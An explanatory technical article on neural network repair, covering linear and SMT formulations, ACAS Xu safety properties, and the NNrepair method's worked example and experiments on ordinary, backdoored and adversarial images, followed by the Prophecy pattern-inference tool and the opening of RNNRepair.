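# Repairing trained neural networks to meet safety properties with constraint-based and model-based methods

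## What it means to repair a trained network

Neural network repair corrects a known fault in a trained network by making a small, targeted change to it, without training a new one. The fault may be a group of images that the network misclassifies, or a safety rule that it breaks on some inputs, such as a rule that a collision-avoidance system must never steer an aircraft towards an intruder. A successful repair removes the fault and preserves the rest of the network's behaviour. The field borrows from two older ones, program repair and formal verification. Program repair tools locate and patch bugs in ordinary software, while formal verification tools prove that a system obeys a rule on every input the rule covers.

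Repair methods differ widely in how they compute the change, and even more in what they guarantee afterwards. Some come with a mathematical proof that the repaired network obeys the rule, while others only improve its score on test data.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

A feed-forward network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, write the value of a neuron N on an input X as

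N(X) = Σ wᵢ · Nᵢ(X) + b

where the Nᵢ are the neurons of the previous layer, the wᵢ are the weights and b is the bias. An activation function then acts on this sum. The one that matters most for repair is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive value and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(v) = max(0, v). A ReLU neuron is on for an input if its sum is positive, and off otherwise. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

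Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. It is a cut-down version of an example in Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = −h₁ + h₂

For x = 0.5 only h₁ is on, and the output is −0.5. For x = 1.5 both neurons are on, with values 1.5 and 0.5, and the output is −1. The record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern of that input. This network has three:

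| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | off | off | y = 0 |
| x between 0 and 1 | on | off | y = −x |
| x above 1 | on | on | y = −1 |

A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Within a region, a ReLU network is a single affine function, in this example a straight line, and it bends only at the borders between regions. Larger networks have the same structure in more dimensions. Their regions are polytopes (flat-sided shapes such as polygons and boxes), and there can be exponentially many of them.

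### Rules for points and rules for regions

A property, or specification, consists of a precondition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. *Prophecy* (2025) gives the usual form, A ⇒ B, which means that the output satisfies B for every input that satisfies A.

If A is a finite list of inputs, the property is a point specification, such as the requirement that 752 given photographs receive given labels. A photograph receives label i when output i exceeds every other output, so the requirement for each photograph is one linear inequality for each of the other outputs. If A is an infinite set of inputs, usually a box or a polytope, the property is a region specification. Robustness properties are region specifications, since they require every input within a small distance of a given image to receive the same label as that image.

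Suppose a property requires the small network's output to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network satisfies the property at x = 0.5 but violates it at every x above 0.8 in that range. Any input on which a network violates a property is a counterexample, so x = 1.5 is one.

### ACAS Xu

Many repair papers test their methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, and later explored neural networks that reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype as an array of 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Network N2,9, for instance, is for the second previous advisory (weak left) and the ninth time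 value (100 seconds).

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best action, the reverse of the convention in image classifiers.

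Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties of these networks, φ1 to φ10. Property φ8 applies to N2,9. In words, it requires that with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network must either repeat "weak left" or declare the aircraft clear of conflict. The precondition A is a box in the five inputs:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760
−π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π
−0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1
600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200
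600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

The intruder is thus behind the aircraft and to its right, on almost the same heading. Condition B is that "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores. N2,9 violates this property, and Katz and colleagues needed about eleven hours of computing to find a counterexample. The "or" in B makes φ8 awkward for repair, because some solvers accept only lists of conditions that must all hold.

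Some other properties already hold, and a repair should preserve them. Property φ3 forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing, and all 42 networks to which it applies satisfy it. Property φ2 is a more doubtful target for repair. It requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 35 of 36 networks violate it. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample shows only that a network violates a property, so somebody has to decide that the property is right before a repair makes sense.

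### The repair problem as a formula

Write N_w for a network with parameters w. Repair is the search for new parameters w′ that solve

minimise ‖w′ − w‖ subject to N_w′(x) ∈ B for every x ∈ A.

The constraint removes the fault, and the objective keeps the parameters close to their original values, on the assumption that the network will then behave much as it did before on other inputs. This is a heuristic, because the formula contains no condition on inputs outside A. Some methods therefore add a list of correctly handled inputs whose outputs must stay the same.

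The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change. Two norms recur in the literature. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all parameters, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. A third measure, often written ℓ0, simply counts the parameters that change. Not every method solves the minimisation: *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, from *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021)

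, notes that most approaches outside verification give no formal guarantee that their fixes are minimal.

The formula also has two quantifiers, since there must exist new parameters for which the network behaves correctly on all inputs in A. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) notes the further difficulty that unknown parameters multiply the values passing through the network, whereas unknown inputs are multiplied only by fixed weights. Repair is therefore generally harder than checking a property.

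Before solving, a repair method must choose which neurons or weights to change, because a solver can rarely handle all of them at once. This step is called fault localisation. The method must also choose an oracle, which supplies the correct behaviour. For a misclassified photograph, the oracle is the right label, but a neuron in the middle of a network has no label, so the method has to find a substitute.

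### Why the last layer is the easy one

Suppose that only the two output weights of the small network may change, and call them a and b. The output is then

y = a · h₁(x) + b · h₂(x)

For a fixed input, h₁ and h₂ are fixed numbers, because nothing before the last layer has changed. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.5a, and at x = 1.5 it is 1.5a + 0.5b, both of which are linear in the unknown weights. In a network of any size, the output before any final activation function is the last weight matrix times a fixed vector, plus the last biases. Linear conditions on the output at a listed input therefore become linear conditions on the weights.

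In this example, the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 at the inputs 0.5 and 1.5. With the original weights, a = −1 and b = 1, the output is outside this range only at 1.5. The smallest repair in the ℓ1 norm changes only a, to about −0.867. The smallest repair in the ℓ∞ norm changes both weights by 0.1, to a = −0.9 and b = 1.1. Minimising the ℓ1 norm tends to make larger changes to fewer weights than minimising the ℓ∞ norm does.

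Both repairs satisfy the point specification but break the rule between the points. At x = 1, the output equals a, which is below −0.8 in both repairs. The weights a = −0.8 and b = 1 satisfy the rule on the whole interval but require a slightly larger change.

Weights in earlier layers behave differently because they determine both how much a neuron contributes to the output and on which inputs it contributes. Let w be the weight from x to h₂, so that h₂ = ReLU(wx − 1). At x = 0.75, increasing w from 1 doesn't change the output until w passes 4/3, when h₂ becomes active and the output starts to rise. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this double role "coupling", and their decoupled networks avoid it.

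The last layer remains a popular target for repair because of its simplicity. *RepTran* (2026) describes PRoViT, which repairs vision transformers (a type of image classifier) and scales because it modifies only the final layer. However, a last-layer repair can only recombine the values that the earlier layers supply, and Usman and colleagues warn that it may not generalise well if the fault lies deeper in the network.

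### What the solvers and verifiers do

A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. An LP solver returns an optimal solution or reports that none exists, and some algorithms do this in polynomial time. Both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms can be expressed in this form by adding variables. For ℓ1, each change Δ has its own variable t with −t ≤ Δ ≤ t, and the solver minimises the sum of the t's. For ℓ∞, all the changes share one t, which the solver minimises.

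An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3, also accepts "or", "not" and "if". It searches over the logical cases, uses a specialised procedure for the arithmetic inside each case, and returns values that satisfy the whole formula or reports that there are none. It can express a ReLU directly, as a choice between on and off, but n neurons may then produce 2ⁿ cases.

A verifier takes a network and a property and searches for an input in A whose output lies outside B. "SAT" (satisfiable) means that the verifier has found a counterexample, and "UNSAT" means that the property holds. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs with rules for ReLUs. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after other attempts to satisfy its ReLU constraint have failed. Given up to four hours for each of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu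 networks, Reluplex solved all eight and Z3 solved none.

Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still includes ACAS Xu as a benchmark, and the fastest tools settled many of its instances within about three seconds. To save time, many verifiers enclose the possible outputs in an approximate bound, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains, and they may fail to prove a true property if the bound is too loose. Rounding errors can also affect verdicts. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against these errors do not guarantee soundness.

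### Retraining, fine-tuning and the four aims of repair

The obvious alternative to repair is to retrain the network on the original data plus the inputs it got wrong. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that this can take days or weeks, that the original data may be private or lost, and that retraining can change the network arbitrarily and introduce new faults. *PRUNE* (2025) adds that a buyer who obtained the network from a third party never had the data. *RepTran* treats retraining and repair as complementary, with retraining for an overall improvement when time and data suffice, and repair for controlled corrections when they do not.

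Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining. The developer continues gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, on the trained network with a small dataset collected after the fault was found. This can cause drawdown, the loss of previously correct behaviour. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned SqueezeNet, an image classifier, until it labelled 752 difficult photographs correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 13.4 or 15.4 percentage points, depending on the training settings. Fine-tuning is also highly sensitive to these settings, and a failed run does not prove that no solution exists, whereas a linear programming (LP) solver can prove this for the weights it may change.

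From these weaknesses Sotoudeh and Thakur derive four aims for a repair method:

| Aim | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The repaired network is correct on all the faulty inputs | Accuracy on the repair set |
| Generalisation | It is also correct on similar inputs | Gain in accuracy on similar inputs outside the repair set |
| Locality | It behaves as before on dissimilar inputs | Drawdown: fall in accuracy on dissimilar inputs |
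| Efficiency | The repair algorithm is fast | Running time |

The aims conflict. An unrepaired network has no drawdown, so a low figure means little without the efficacy beside it. Drawdown can also hide damage because it is the difference between two accuracies. If ten images become wrong and ten others become right, the changes cancel out. Whether this matters depends on the application. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2023), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, report that some industrial users care about overall accuracy, while others insist that no individual case get worse.

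### Tested repairs and proved repairs

Usman and colleagues, like many others, judge their repairs by accuracy on test sets. This accuracy estimates how the repaired network will perform on similar data, but it guarantees nothing about any input outside the test set. Nakagawa and colleagues ran into this limit at Fujitsu when they used a search-based tool to repair a classifier of car images, running each of 66 configurations ten times. For front and rear views of cars, they found a configuration that made no correctly classified test image misclassified, although it repaired few images. They found no such configuration for partly hidden cars. They consider such regressions inherently difficult to suppress on unknown data because a repair can only use known data.

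A proved repair comes with an argument that N_w′(x) ∈ B for every x ∈ A. For a point specification, anyone can confirm this by running the network on every listed point. The solver's main contribution in that case is a proof that no smaller repair of the chosen weights exists, or that no repair of them exists at all. For a region specification, running the network on individual inputs is not enough, so the proof must come from how the method constructs the repair or from a verifier that checks the repaired network afterwards.

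Even then, the proof covers only the inputs in A. A network with a proved repair of φ8 could still violate φ3, unless φ3 was among the constraints or a verifier confirms that it still holds. Generalisation and drawdown concern inputs outside A, and for most proved repairs they are still measured rather than proved.

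## NNrepair: correcting an image classifier with a constraint solver

NNrepair, which Usman and colleagues presented at the verification conference CAV in 2021, repairs image classifiers against a point specification. It needs a trained network and two lists of labelled images: failing inputs, which the network gets wrong, and passing inputs, which it gets right. It picks a few suspicious weights in a single layer and uses the solver Z3 to look for changes to them that satisfy conditions from both lists. These conditions are meant to correct the failing inputs while keeping the passing inputs correct.

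NNrepair can repair either the last layer or an inner one. For the last layer, the oracle is the correct label of each image. An inner layer is harder to repair because a changed weight's effect passes through every later ReLU before reaching the output. Usman and colleagues expected that using the label there would produce too many constraints to manage, so they looked for a condition on the inner layer itself that could replace the label as the oracle.

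### Activation patterns as a substitute for labels

Usman and colleagues chose a partial activation pattern, σ, as the condition. It marks some neurons of one layer as on and some as off, and leaves the rest free. An input satisfies σ if every marked neuron is in its marked state. If the network labels every input that satisfies σ as C, then σ is a rule for recognising class C at an intermediate layer, and they call it a correct-label pattern.

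*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath et al., 2019) had already described how to find such patterns. The method runs the network on many inputs, records which neurons in the layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the label from this record. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about individual neurons, and each path through it that ends in a single label gives one pattern. A pattern's support is the number of inputs that satisfy it, and NNrepair keeps the pattern with the highest support for each class.

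A pattern found this way fits the data it came from but may fail on other inputs. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* calls such patterns "likely" properties and describes how to check each one with a single call to a verifier. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the user can add more neurons to the pattern or retrain the tree with the counterexample included. NNrepair skips this check and relies on high support instead.

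### Finding the suspicious weights

For an inner-layer repair, NNrepair compares each failing input with the pattern for its correct class. A neuron is suspicious if the pattern marks it as on but it is off for the failing input, or the reverse. A last-layer repair needs no comparison because the neuron for the correct class is the one whose output is too low.

A neuron can have hundreds of incoming weights, so NNrepair ranks them. Take the weight wᵢ on the connection from neuron Nᵢ in the previous layer. Its defect score is

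Score = (average of |Nᵢ(X) · wᵢ| over the failing inputs) − (average of |Nᵢ(X) · wᵢ| over the passing inputs)

where Nᵢ(X) is the value that Nᵢ passes on, after its ReLU. A high score means that the connection carries more signal when the network is wrong than when it is right. This is a statistical hint, and nothing in the formula tests whether changing the weight would help. In the experiments, NNrepair changed the weights with scores in the top 10% for an inner layer and the five highest-scoring weights per class for the last layer.

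### Turning the changes into unknowns

NNrepair adds an unknown δᵢ to each chosen weight, then runs the network on the listed images using a simple form of concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") execution. *Badger* (2018) describes symbolic execution as running a program on symbols instead of actual inputs, exploring every branch and collecting the conditions that lead to each one. Concolic execution also runs the program on an actual input, so it can follow the one path that input takes. In NNrepair, the images are the concrete inputs and the δ's are the symbols.

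NNrepair builds on *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021), which translates a trained network into a Java program that Symbolic PathFinder, an existing software analysis tool, can execute. The user can declare either the inputs or the weights symbolic, and NNrepair does this for the weights.

For a suspicious neuron N and an image X, the run produces the expression

Sym(N, X) = Σᵢ (wᵢ + δᵢ) · Nᵢ(X) + Σⱼ wⱼ · Nⱼ(X) + b

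The first sum covers the weights that may change and the second covers the others. The values from the earlier layers are fixed, so the expression is linear in the δ's.

For an inner-layer repair of class C, NNrepair then requires, for each suspicious neuron N and each listed image X, that Sym(N, X) > 0 if the pattern marks N on and Sym(N, X) ≤ 0 if it marks N off. For a last-layer repair, it requires the output for class C to exceed every other output. Both give Z3 linear inequalities with no ReLU. The pattern thus makes an inner layer as easy to solve as the last one, but the repair then relies on the assumption that the network assigns class C to any image that satisfies the pattern. Z3 guarantees that the listed images satisfy the pattern, not that they get the right label.

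NNrepair also limits the size of the δ's but does not minimise them, so it solves a looser problem than the minimisation in the repair formula.

### The two-input example

Usman and colleagues illustrate both kinds of repair on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and no biases:

N₀ = ReLU(−x₀ + 2x₁), N₁ = ReLU(0.5x₀ + x₁)

N₂ = ReLU(2N₀ − 1.5N₁), N₃ = ReLU(−0.5N₀ + 3N₁)

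y₀ = −1.5N₂ + 2N₃, y₁ = 2.5N₂ + 1.5N₃

The network assigns class 0 if y₀ > y₁, and class 1 otherwise. With the original weights, the six inputs of the example give these values:

| Input (x₀, x₁) | Correct class | N₀ | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ = (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| X₁ = (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| X₂ = (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| X₃ = (−1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 0 |
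| X₄ = (1.5, 2) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.875 | 7 |
| X₅ = (0.6, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 3.2 |

The failing input is X₄. Both network outputs for it equal 12.6875, and the network breaks the tie in favour of class 1, although the correct class is 0.

The inner-layer repair starts from the passing inputs of class 0, X₀ and X₂. N₂ is off and N₃ is on for both, so this is the pattern for class 0. For X₄ both neurons are on, which makes N₂ the suspicious neuron. On the connection from N₀ to N₂, X₄ produces a value of 2 × 2.5 = 5, and the passing inputs X₀ to X₃ produce 3 on average, so the score is the difference, 2. On the connection from N₁, the values are 4.125 and 1.3125, so the score is about 2.81. NNrepair therefore changes the second weight, from −1.5 to −1.5 + δ.

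To turn N₂ off for X₄, δ must satisfy

2 · 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) · 2.75 ≤ 0

which means that δ can be at most about −0.318. The two passing inputs of class 0 must keep N₂ off, which requires δ ≤ 0.167 for X₀ and δ ≤ 1.5 for X₂. The paper prints a different condition for X₂ because it omits a ReLU and enters N₀ as −1 instead of 0. The slip is harmless here, since X₄ sets the tightest limit. The paper's solution is δ = −0.4, which changes the weight to −1.9. A slightly smaller change would have been enough.

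With the new weight, the sum for N₂ on X₄ is 5 − 5.225 = −0.225, so N₂ is off. The outputs become y₀ = 14 and y₁ = 10.5, so the network puts X₄ in class 0. (The paper prints 13.3 for y₀, but its weights give 14.) The pattern happens to hold for every input to this network, because whenever N₂ is off and N₃ is on, y₀ is 2N₃ and y₁ is only 1.5N₃.

In the second half of the example, the repaired network puts X₅ in class 0 although it belongs to class 1. Usman and colleagues introduce X₅ as a typical adversarial input, a slightly altered copy of X₁ that crosses the decision boundary. With the original weights, however, X₅ gives y₀ = 5.125 and y₁ = 6.925, so the original network classifies it correctly. The first repair caused the error by lowering N₂ from 0.85 to 0.33. All the conditions in that repair came from inputs of class 0, so none required inputs of class 1 to stay correctly classified.

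An inner-layer repair cannot correct X₅, because both N₂ and N₃ are on for it, exactly as for the correctly classified X₁. There is no neuron to call suspicious. NNrepair turns to the last layer, where the neuron to change is y₁. Its connection from N₂ scores −2.75 and its connection from N₃ scores 0.45, so the weight from N₃ becomes 1.5 + δ. For X₅ the condition is

2.5 · 0.33 + (1.5 + δ) · 3.2 > 5.905

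or δ > 0.0875. The inputs of class 0 require δ < 0.5. The paper chooses δ = 0.1, and the weight rises to 1.6. The outputs at each stage, recomputed from the weights, are:

| Input | Correct class | Original y₀, y₁ | After −1.5 → −1.9 | After 1.5 → 1.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 0 | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 8, 6.4 |
| X₁ | 1 | 0.25, 9.25 | 0.85, 8.25 | 0.85, 8.45 |
| X₂ | 0 | 3, 2.25 | 3, 2.25 | 3, 2.4 |
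| X₃ | 1 | −7.875, 13.125 | −7.575, 12.625 | −7.575, 12.625 |
| X₄ | 0 | 12.6875, 12.6875 (wrong) | 14, 10.5 | 14, 11.2 |
| X₅ | 1 | 5.125, 6.925 | 5.905, 5.625 (wrong) | 5.905, 5.945 |

All six inputs are now correct, but X₅ only by 0.04.

### One expert per class

Solving for all ten classes of an image classifier at once would be very difficult, so NNrepair solves for one class at a time. Each solution gives a separate repaired network, which Usman and colleagues call an expert for that class. An expert correctly labels more images of its own class than the original network does, but it also tends to assign images of other classes to that class, as the first repair did with X₅.

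The experts then have to act as one classifier. One option is to run them all and collect those that assign the image to their own class. If there are none, the original network decides, and if there is exactly one, its label wins. If several experts claim the image, NNrepair offers three ways to settle the conflict:

- Naive: return to the label of the original network.
- Confidence: take the expert whose output for its own class is largest in absolute value.
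- Voting: let the other experts vote on the competing labels.

The other option, Merged, combines the experts into a single network before classifying any inputs. In the last layer, each expert changes the weights of a different output neuron, so NNrepair applies all the changes together. In an inner layer, several experts may change the same weight, so NNrepair averages their δ's.

Users can also filter the experts first, keeping only those whose F1 score on the training data exceeds that of the original network. The F1 score combines precision (the share of inputs an expert assigns to its class that belong there) and recall (the share of inputs in that class that the expert identifies).

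For a last-layer repair, Z3 guarantees that each expert labels its own listed images correctly. This guarantee doesn't extend to the combined classifier, because another expert may assign the same image to a different class with more confidence. Merging the experts into one network also loses the guarantee. Each expert's conditions compare its output with the original outputs for the other nine classes, and merging changes those outputs too. An averaged δ need not satisfy any single expert's inequalities.

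### Three tests

Usman and colleagues tested NNrepair on two common image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects). For MNIST they used two architectures, with accuracies of 96.34% and 98.89%. The CIFAR-10 network has 15 layers, 890,000 parameters and an accuracy of 81.04%.

In the first test, the repair was meant to improve ordinary accuracy, using only images from the original training set. In the second, it had to restore the correct labels on images that triggered a backdoor. An attacker had added a small white square to the bottom right corner of 600 training images, so that the network learned to label any MNIST digit with the square a 7 and any CIFAR-10 picture with the square a horse. In the third, the failing inputs were adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts each pixel by a small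 amount, here 0.05, in the direction that increases the network's error.

Inner-layer repairs targeted the fully connected layer just before the output, which had 100 to 512 neurons depending on the network. Fault localisation found one to ten suspicious neurons. Last-layer repairs used five failing and five passing images per class as input to Z3. The backdoor and adversarial tests also added 0, 10, 50 or 100 passing images from the ordinary training set to protect accuracy on clean images.

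The table gives the best results from the main comparison, in percentage points. "Target" means ordinary test images in the first three rows, images with the white square in the next two, and adversarial images in the last two.

| Network | Target accuracy before | Inner layer: target | Inner layer: clean | Last layer: target | Last layer: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, weaker | 96.34% | +0.20 | same | 0 | same |
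| MNIST, stronger | 98.89% | +0.02 | same | 0 | same |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.04% | +0.03 | same | +0.16 | same |
| MNIST, backdoor | 10.38% | +1.81 | −0.01 | +45.56 | −3.11 |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 15.89% | +0.81 | +0.02 | +3.77 | −0.61 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 28.37% | +3.87 | −4.15 | +10.40 | −3.14 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 35.96% | +0.34 | −0.07 | +0.27 | −0.27 |

The gains in ordinary accuracy are tiny. The 0.20-point gain on the weaker MNIST network is 20 images out of 10,000. The zeros for last-layer repair on MNIST occur because the filter rejected every expert and left the original network in place. Without the filter, merging the last-layer experts lowered the weaker network's accuracy to 84.55%.

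By far the largest gain is on the MNIST backdoor, where accuracy on images with the square rose from 10.38% to 55.94%. The repaired network still misclassifies 44% of these images, and clean accuracy fell from 98.63% to 95.52%. With the filter on, no expert passed, perhaps because the filter scores experts on training data in which only about one image in a hundred carries the square. With the filter off, Confidence and Merged both reached 55.94%, while Naive and Voting left accuracy at 10.38%, probably because the expert for 7 still classifies images with the square as 7. Naive then falls back on the original network, which also labels them 7, and in Voting most of the other experts probably vote for 7 as well.

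Usman and colleagues point out that NNrepair works without knowledge of the trigger itself. However, it needs correctly labeled images containing the square, so the network's owner must already have noticed some of the attacker's images.

NNrepair raised accuracy on adversarial MNIST images from 28.37% to as much as 38.77%, depending on how many ordinary passing images it used. With none, the merged last-layer repair reached 36.17% on adversarial images and 93.59% on clean ones. Using ten improved these to 38.77% and 94.73%. Increasing the number to 100 raised clean accuracy to 95.35% but lowered adversarial accuracy to 38.07%.

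The paper reports several different accuracy gains on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Its main comparison gives a gain of 0.34 points for inner-layer repair, which it also calls the best result, but the appendix lists a gain of 1.80 points when the repair includes ten ordinary passing images. The highest accuracy in the appendix's detailed results is 37.96%, a gain of 2.00 points, using the Confidence strategy with no passing images and the filter off. This setting lowered clean accuracy by 0.45 points. Even the highest gain is small, since the network still misclassifies more than 60% of the adversarial images.

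These numbers are probably a little optimistic, because Usman and colleagues reported the setting that did best on the test set. They had tried four ways of combining experts, with and without the filter, and up to four amounts of ordinary passing images. They acknowledge that a user would need a separate validation set to choose among the strategies.

Repairing the inner layer worked better on ordinary MNIST and adversarial CIFAR-10, while repairing the last layer worked better in all other cases. Usman and colleagues think inner-layer repair is more promising for large networks, but their results offer little support for this so far, since no inner-layer repair in the main comparison gained more than 3.87 points.

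### Time to repair and time to run

Z3 found each expert's solution within a minute. Producing the constraints took 15 to 60 minutes per expert on a desktop-class processor, depending on the number of images. Producing them for ten experts in sequence therefore takes 2.5 to 10 hours, although separate images can be processed in parallel. For inner-layer repair of the CIFAR-10 networks with 100 ordinary passing images, the symbolic execution did not finish within the time limit.

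A repaired classifier may also run more slowly. All experts share the layers before the repair, so those run only once per image, but the repaired layer and everything after it must run separately for each expert. On the weaker MNIST network, the classifier took 1.04 times as long per image as the original after a last-layer repair, and 7.76 times as long after an inner-layer repair. The inner layer has about 74,000 weights (128 neurons with 576 incoming weights each), compared with 1,280 in the last layer. Keeping only three experts reduced the inner-layer factor to 3.07. A merged network is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

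### Comparison with MODE

MODE, a debugging tool from 2018, repairs networks by retraining them. It identifies the features most responsible for errors on a given class, selects unused training images that bear on these features, and trains the network further on them. Usman and colleagues ran it ten times on each of their ordinary MNIST networks. On average, MODE raised the weaker network's accuracy by 0.37 points, compared with 0.20 for NNrepair, and lowered the stronger network's accuracy by 0.40 points. None of the ten runs improved the stronger network, whereas NNrepair raised its accuracy by 0.02 points.

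Usman and colleagues conclude that NNrepair and MODE perform similarly and that retraining can do better on weak networks. The comparison covers only two small networks and only ordinary accuracy, which NNrepair improved least. They did not run MODE on the backdoor or adversarial tests, and they call for more comparisons with retraining and fine-tuning.

Reproducing the results may take some work. Usman and colleagues promised to put code, constraint files and solutions in a public repository. But according to ProVerB, a catalogue of verification tools last updated in February 2023, the repository contained only the data for the experiments, without the tool itself.

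### Where the method runs out

Usman and colleagues state that NNrepair provides no formal guarantees. They add that a guarantee of better overall accuracy would be hard to formulate, because nobody has a formal specification of what makes an image a 7 or a horse.

The inner-layer oracle is one weak point. In the experiments, the average support of the patterns was between 1,013 and 2,502 out of roughly 6,000 training images per class. A typical pattern therefore covered between a sixth and two fifths of its class, and the network correctly classified many other images of the class that did not satisfy it. Making a misclassified image satisfy the pattern is one way to correct it, but this may require a larger change than necessary. The oracle also provides no guidance when a misclassified image already satisfies the pattern for its correct class, as with X₅.

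The solver also limits the repair, because Z3 must satisfy all the conditions together and cannot correct four images and give up on the fifth. For the last layer, Usman and colleagues found that using more images or more weights often made the constraints unsatisfiable, while using fewer might not improve the network. The extra images are the more likely cause of the unsatisfiability. Freeing another weight can't by itself make a solvable system unsolvable, because Z3 could leave that weight unchanged. They settled on ten images per class, a very small sample from which to infer a correction for thousands of others, which may explain why the repairs generalised so unevenly.

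NNrepair changes only one layer. Usman and colleagues suggest repeating single-layer repairs across several layers but did not test this. Search-based tools such as Arachne also change only weights near the output, while the decoupled networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur allow provable repairs of inner layers.

### Prophecy: testing and proving the patterns

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, three members of the NNrepair team, later turned the pattern inference into an automated tool, which they describe in *Prophecy*. The tool's patterns can include thresholds on a neuron's value, such as "neuron 7 is at most 5.23", as well as whether the neuron is on or off. The tool also tests each pattern on images that were not used to train the decision tree, and it can pass a pattern to the verifier Marabou, which tries to prove it.

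The tests indicate how far an unproved pattern can be trusted. On a small MNIST network, *Prophecy* reports an on/off pattern for the digit 2 in a layer of 32 neurons. The pattern held for all 917 training images that satisfied it, but for only 94.66% of the held-out images that did. It covered 18.44% of the relevant held-out images.

To prove the pattern, Marabou searches separately for an input that satisfies it but receives each of the nine other labels. For the digit 2, it ruled out six labels and timed out on the other three, taking about 20 minutes in total. A threshold pattern for the digit 5 took only 15 seconds to prove, but it concerns the last fully connected layer, which has ten neurons for the ten digits. Little computation remained between that pattern and the output. NNrepair repairs layers further back, where the proof is harder.

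A successful proof also has a limited scope. To keep the search manageable, the tool confines each pixel and each neuron in the layer to the range between its lowest and highest values across the training images that satisfy the pattern. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the search to the neuron values of a single image and, if that fails too, to that image alone. The last attempt always succeeds, but its proof covers only that one input.

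A stronger proof, useful for repair, would show that a pattern implies the correct label through the later layers alone, as in the two-input example. That implication would still hold after any change to the weights before those layers. After an inner-layer repair, every input that satisfied the pattern would therefore have the correct label, whether or not it was on the list. NNrepair does not attempt such a proof.

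The same patterns can also protect a network without changing it. *Prophecy* describes AntidoteRT, a tool that uses the patterns while the network runs to detect images that probably contain a backdoor trigger and to estimate their correct labels.

To see whether pattern inference extends to larger models, the three researchers applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They collected 400 images of cars and trucks that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified, recorded 263,168 neuron values for each, and extracted rules in 81 seconds. The rules were always right on the training images, but on held-out images the rule for correct classifications was right 66.99% of the time and the rule for errors 36.36%. The percentages imply a held-out set of 100 correctly classified images and 49 errors, so predicting "correct" for every image would have been right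 67.1% of the time. With so few images and so many neurons, a decision tree can easily find patterns that fit the training images by chance. The researchers see the rules as a sign of potential, but the rules are still too unreliable to serve as an oracle for repairing a model like CLIP.

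## RNNRepair: tracing a recurrent network's errors to its training data

*RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021) looks for the training examples behind an error, whereas NNrepair corrects misclassified images by solving for new weights. RNNRepair creates new examples to counteract the old ones, adds them to the training data and retrains the network. It doesn't prove any property of the retrained network, even for the inputs it is meant to correct. Lists of repair methods often include RNNRepair beside tools that avoid retraining, although it changes the weights only by retraining on the expanded data.

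### Networks that read in steps

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one segment at a time. After each segment it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state:

hₜ = G(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the segment at step t and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous step. The function G uses the same weights at every step, and the hidden state is the network's only record of what came earlier. An output function Y turns a hidden state into a label. The network classifies a sentence by the label at the last word, but applying Y after each earlier word gives a provisional label.

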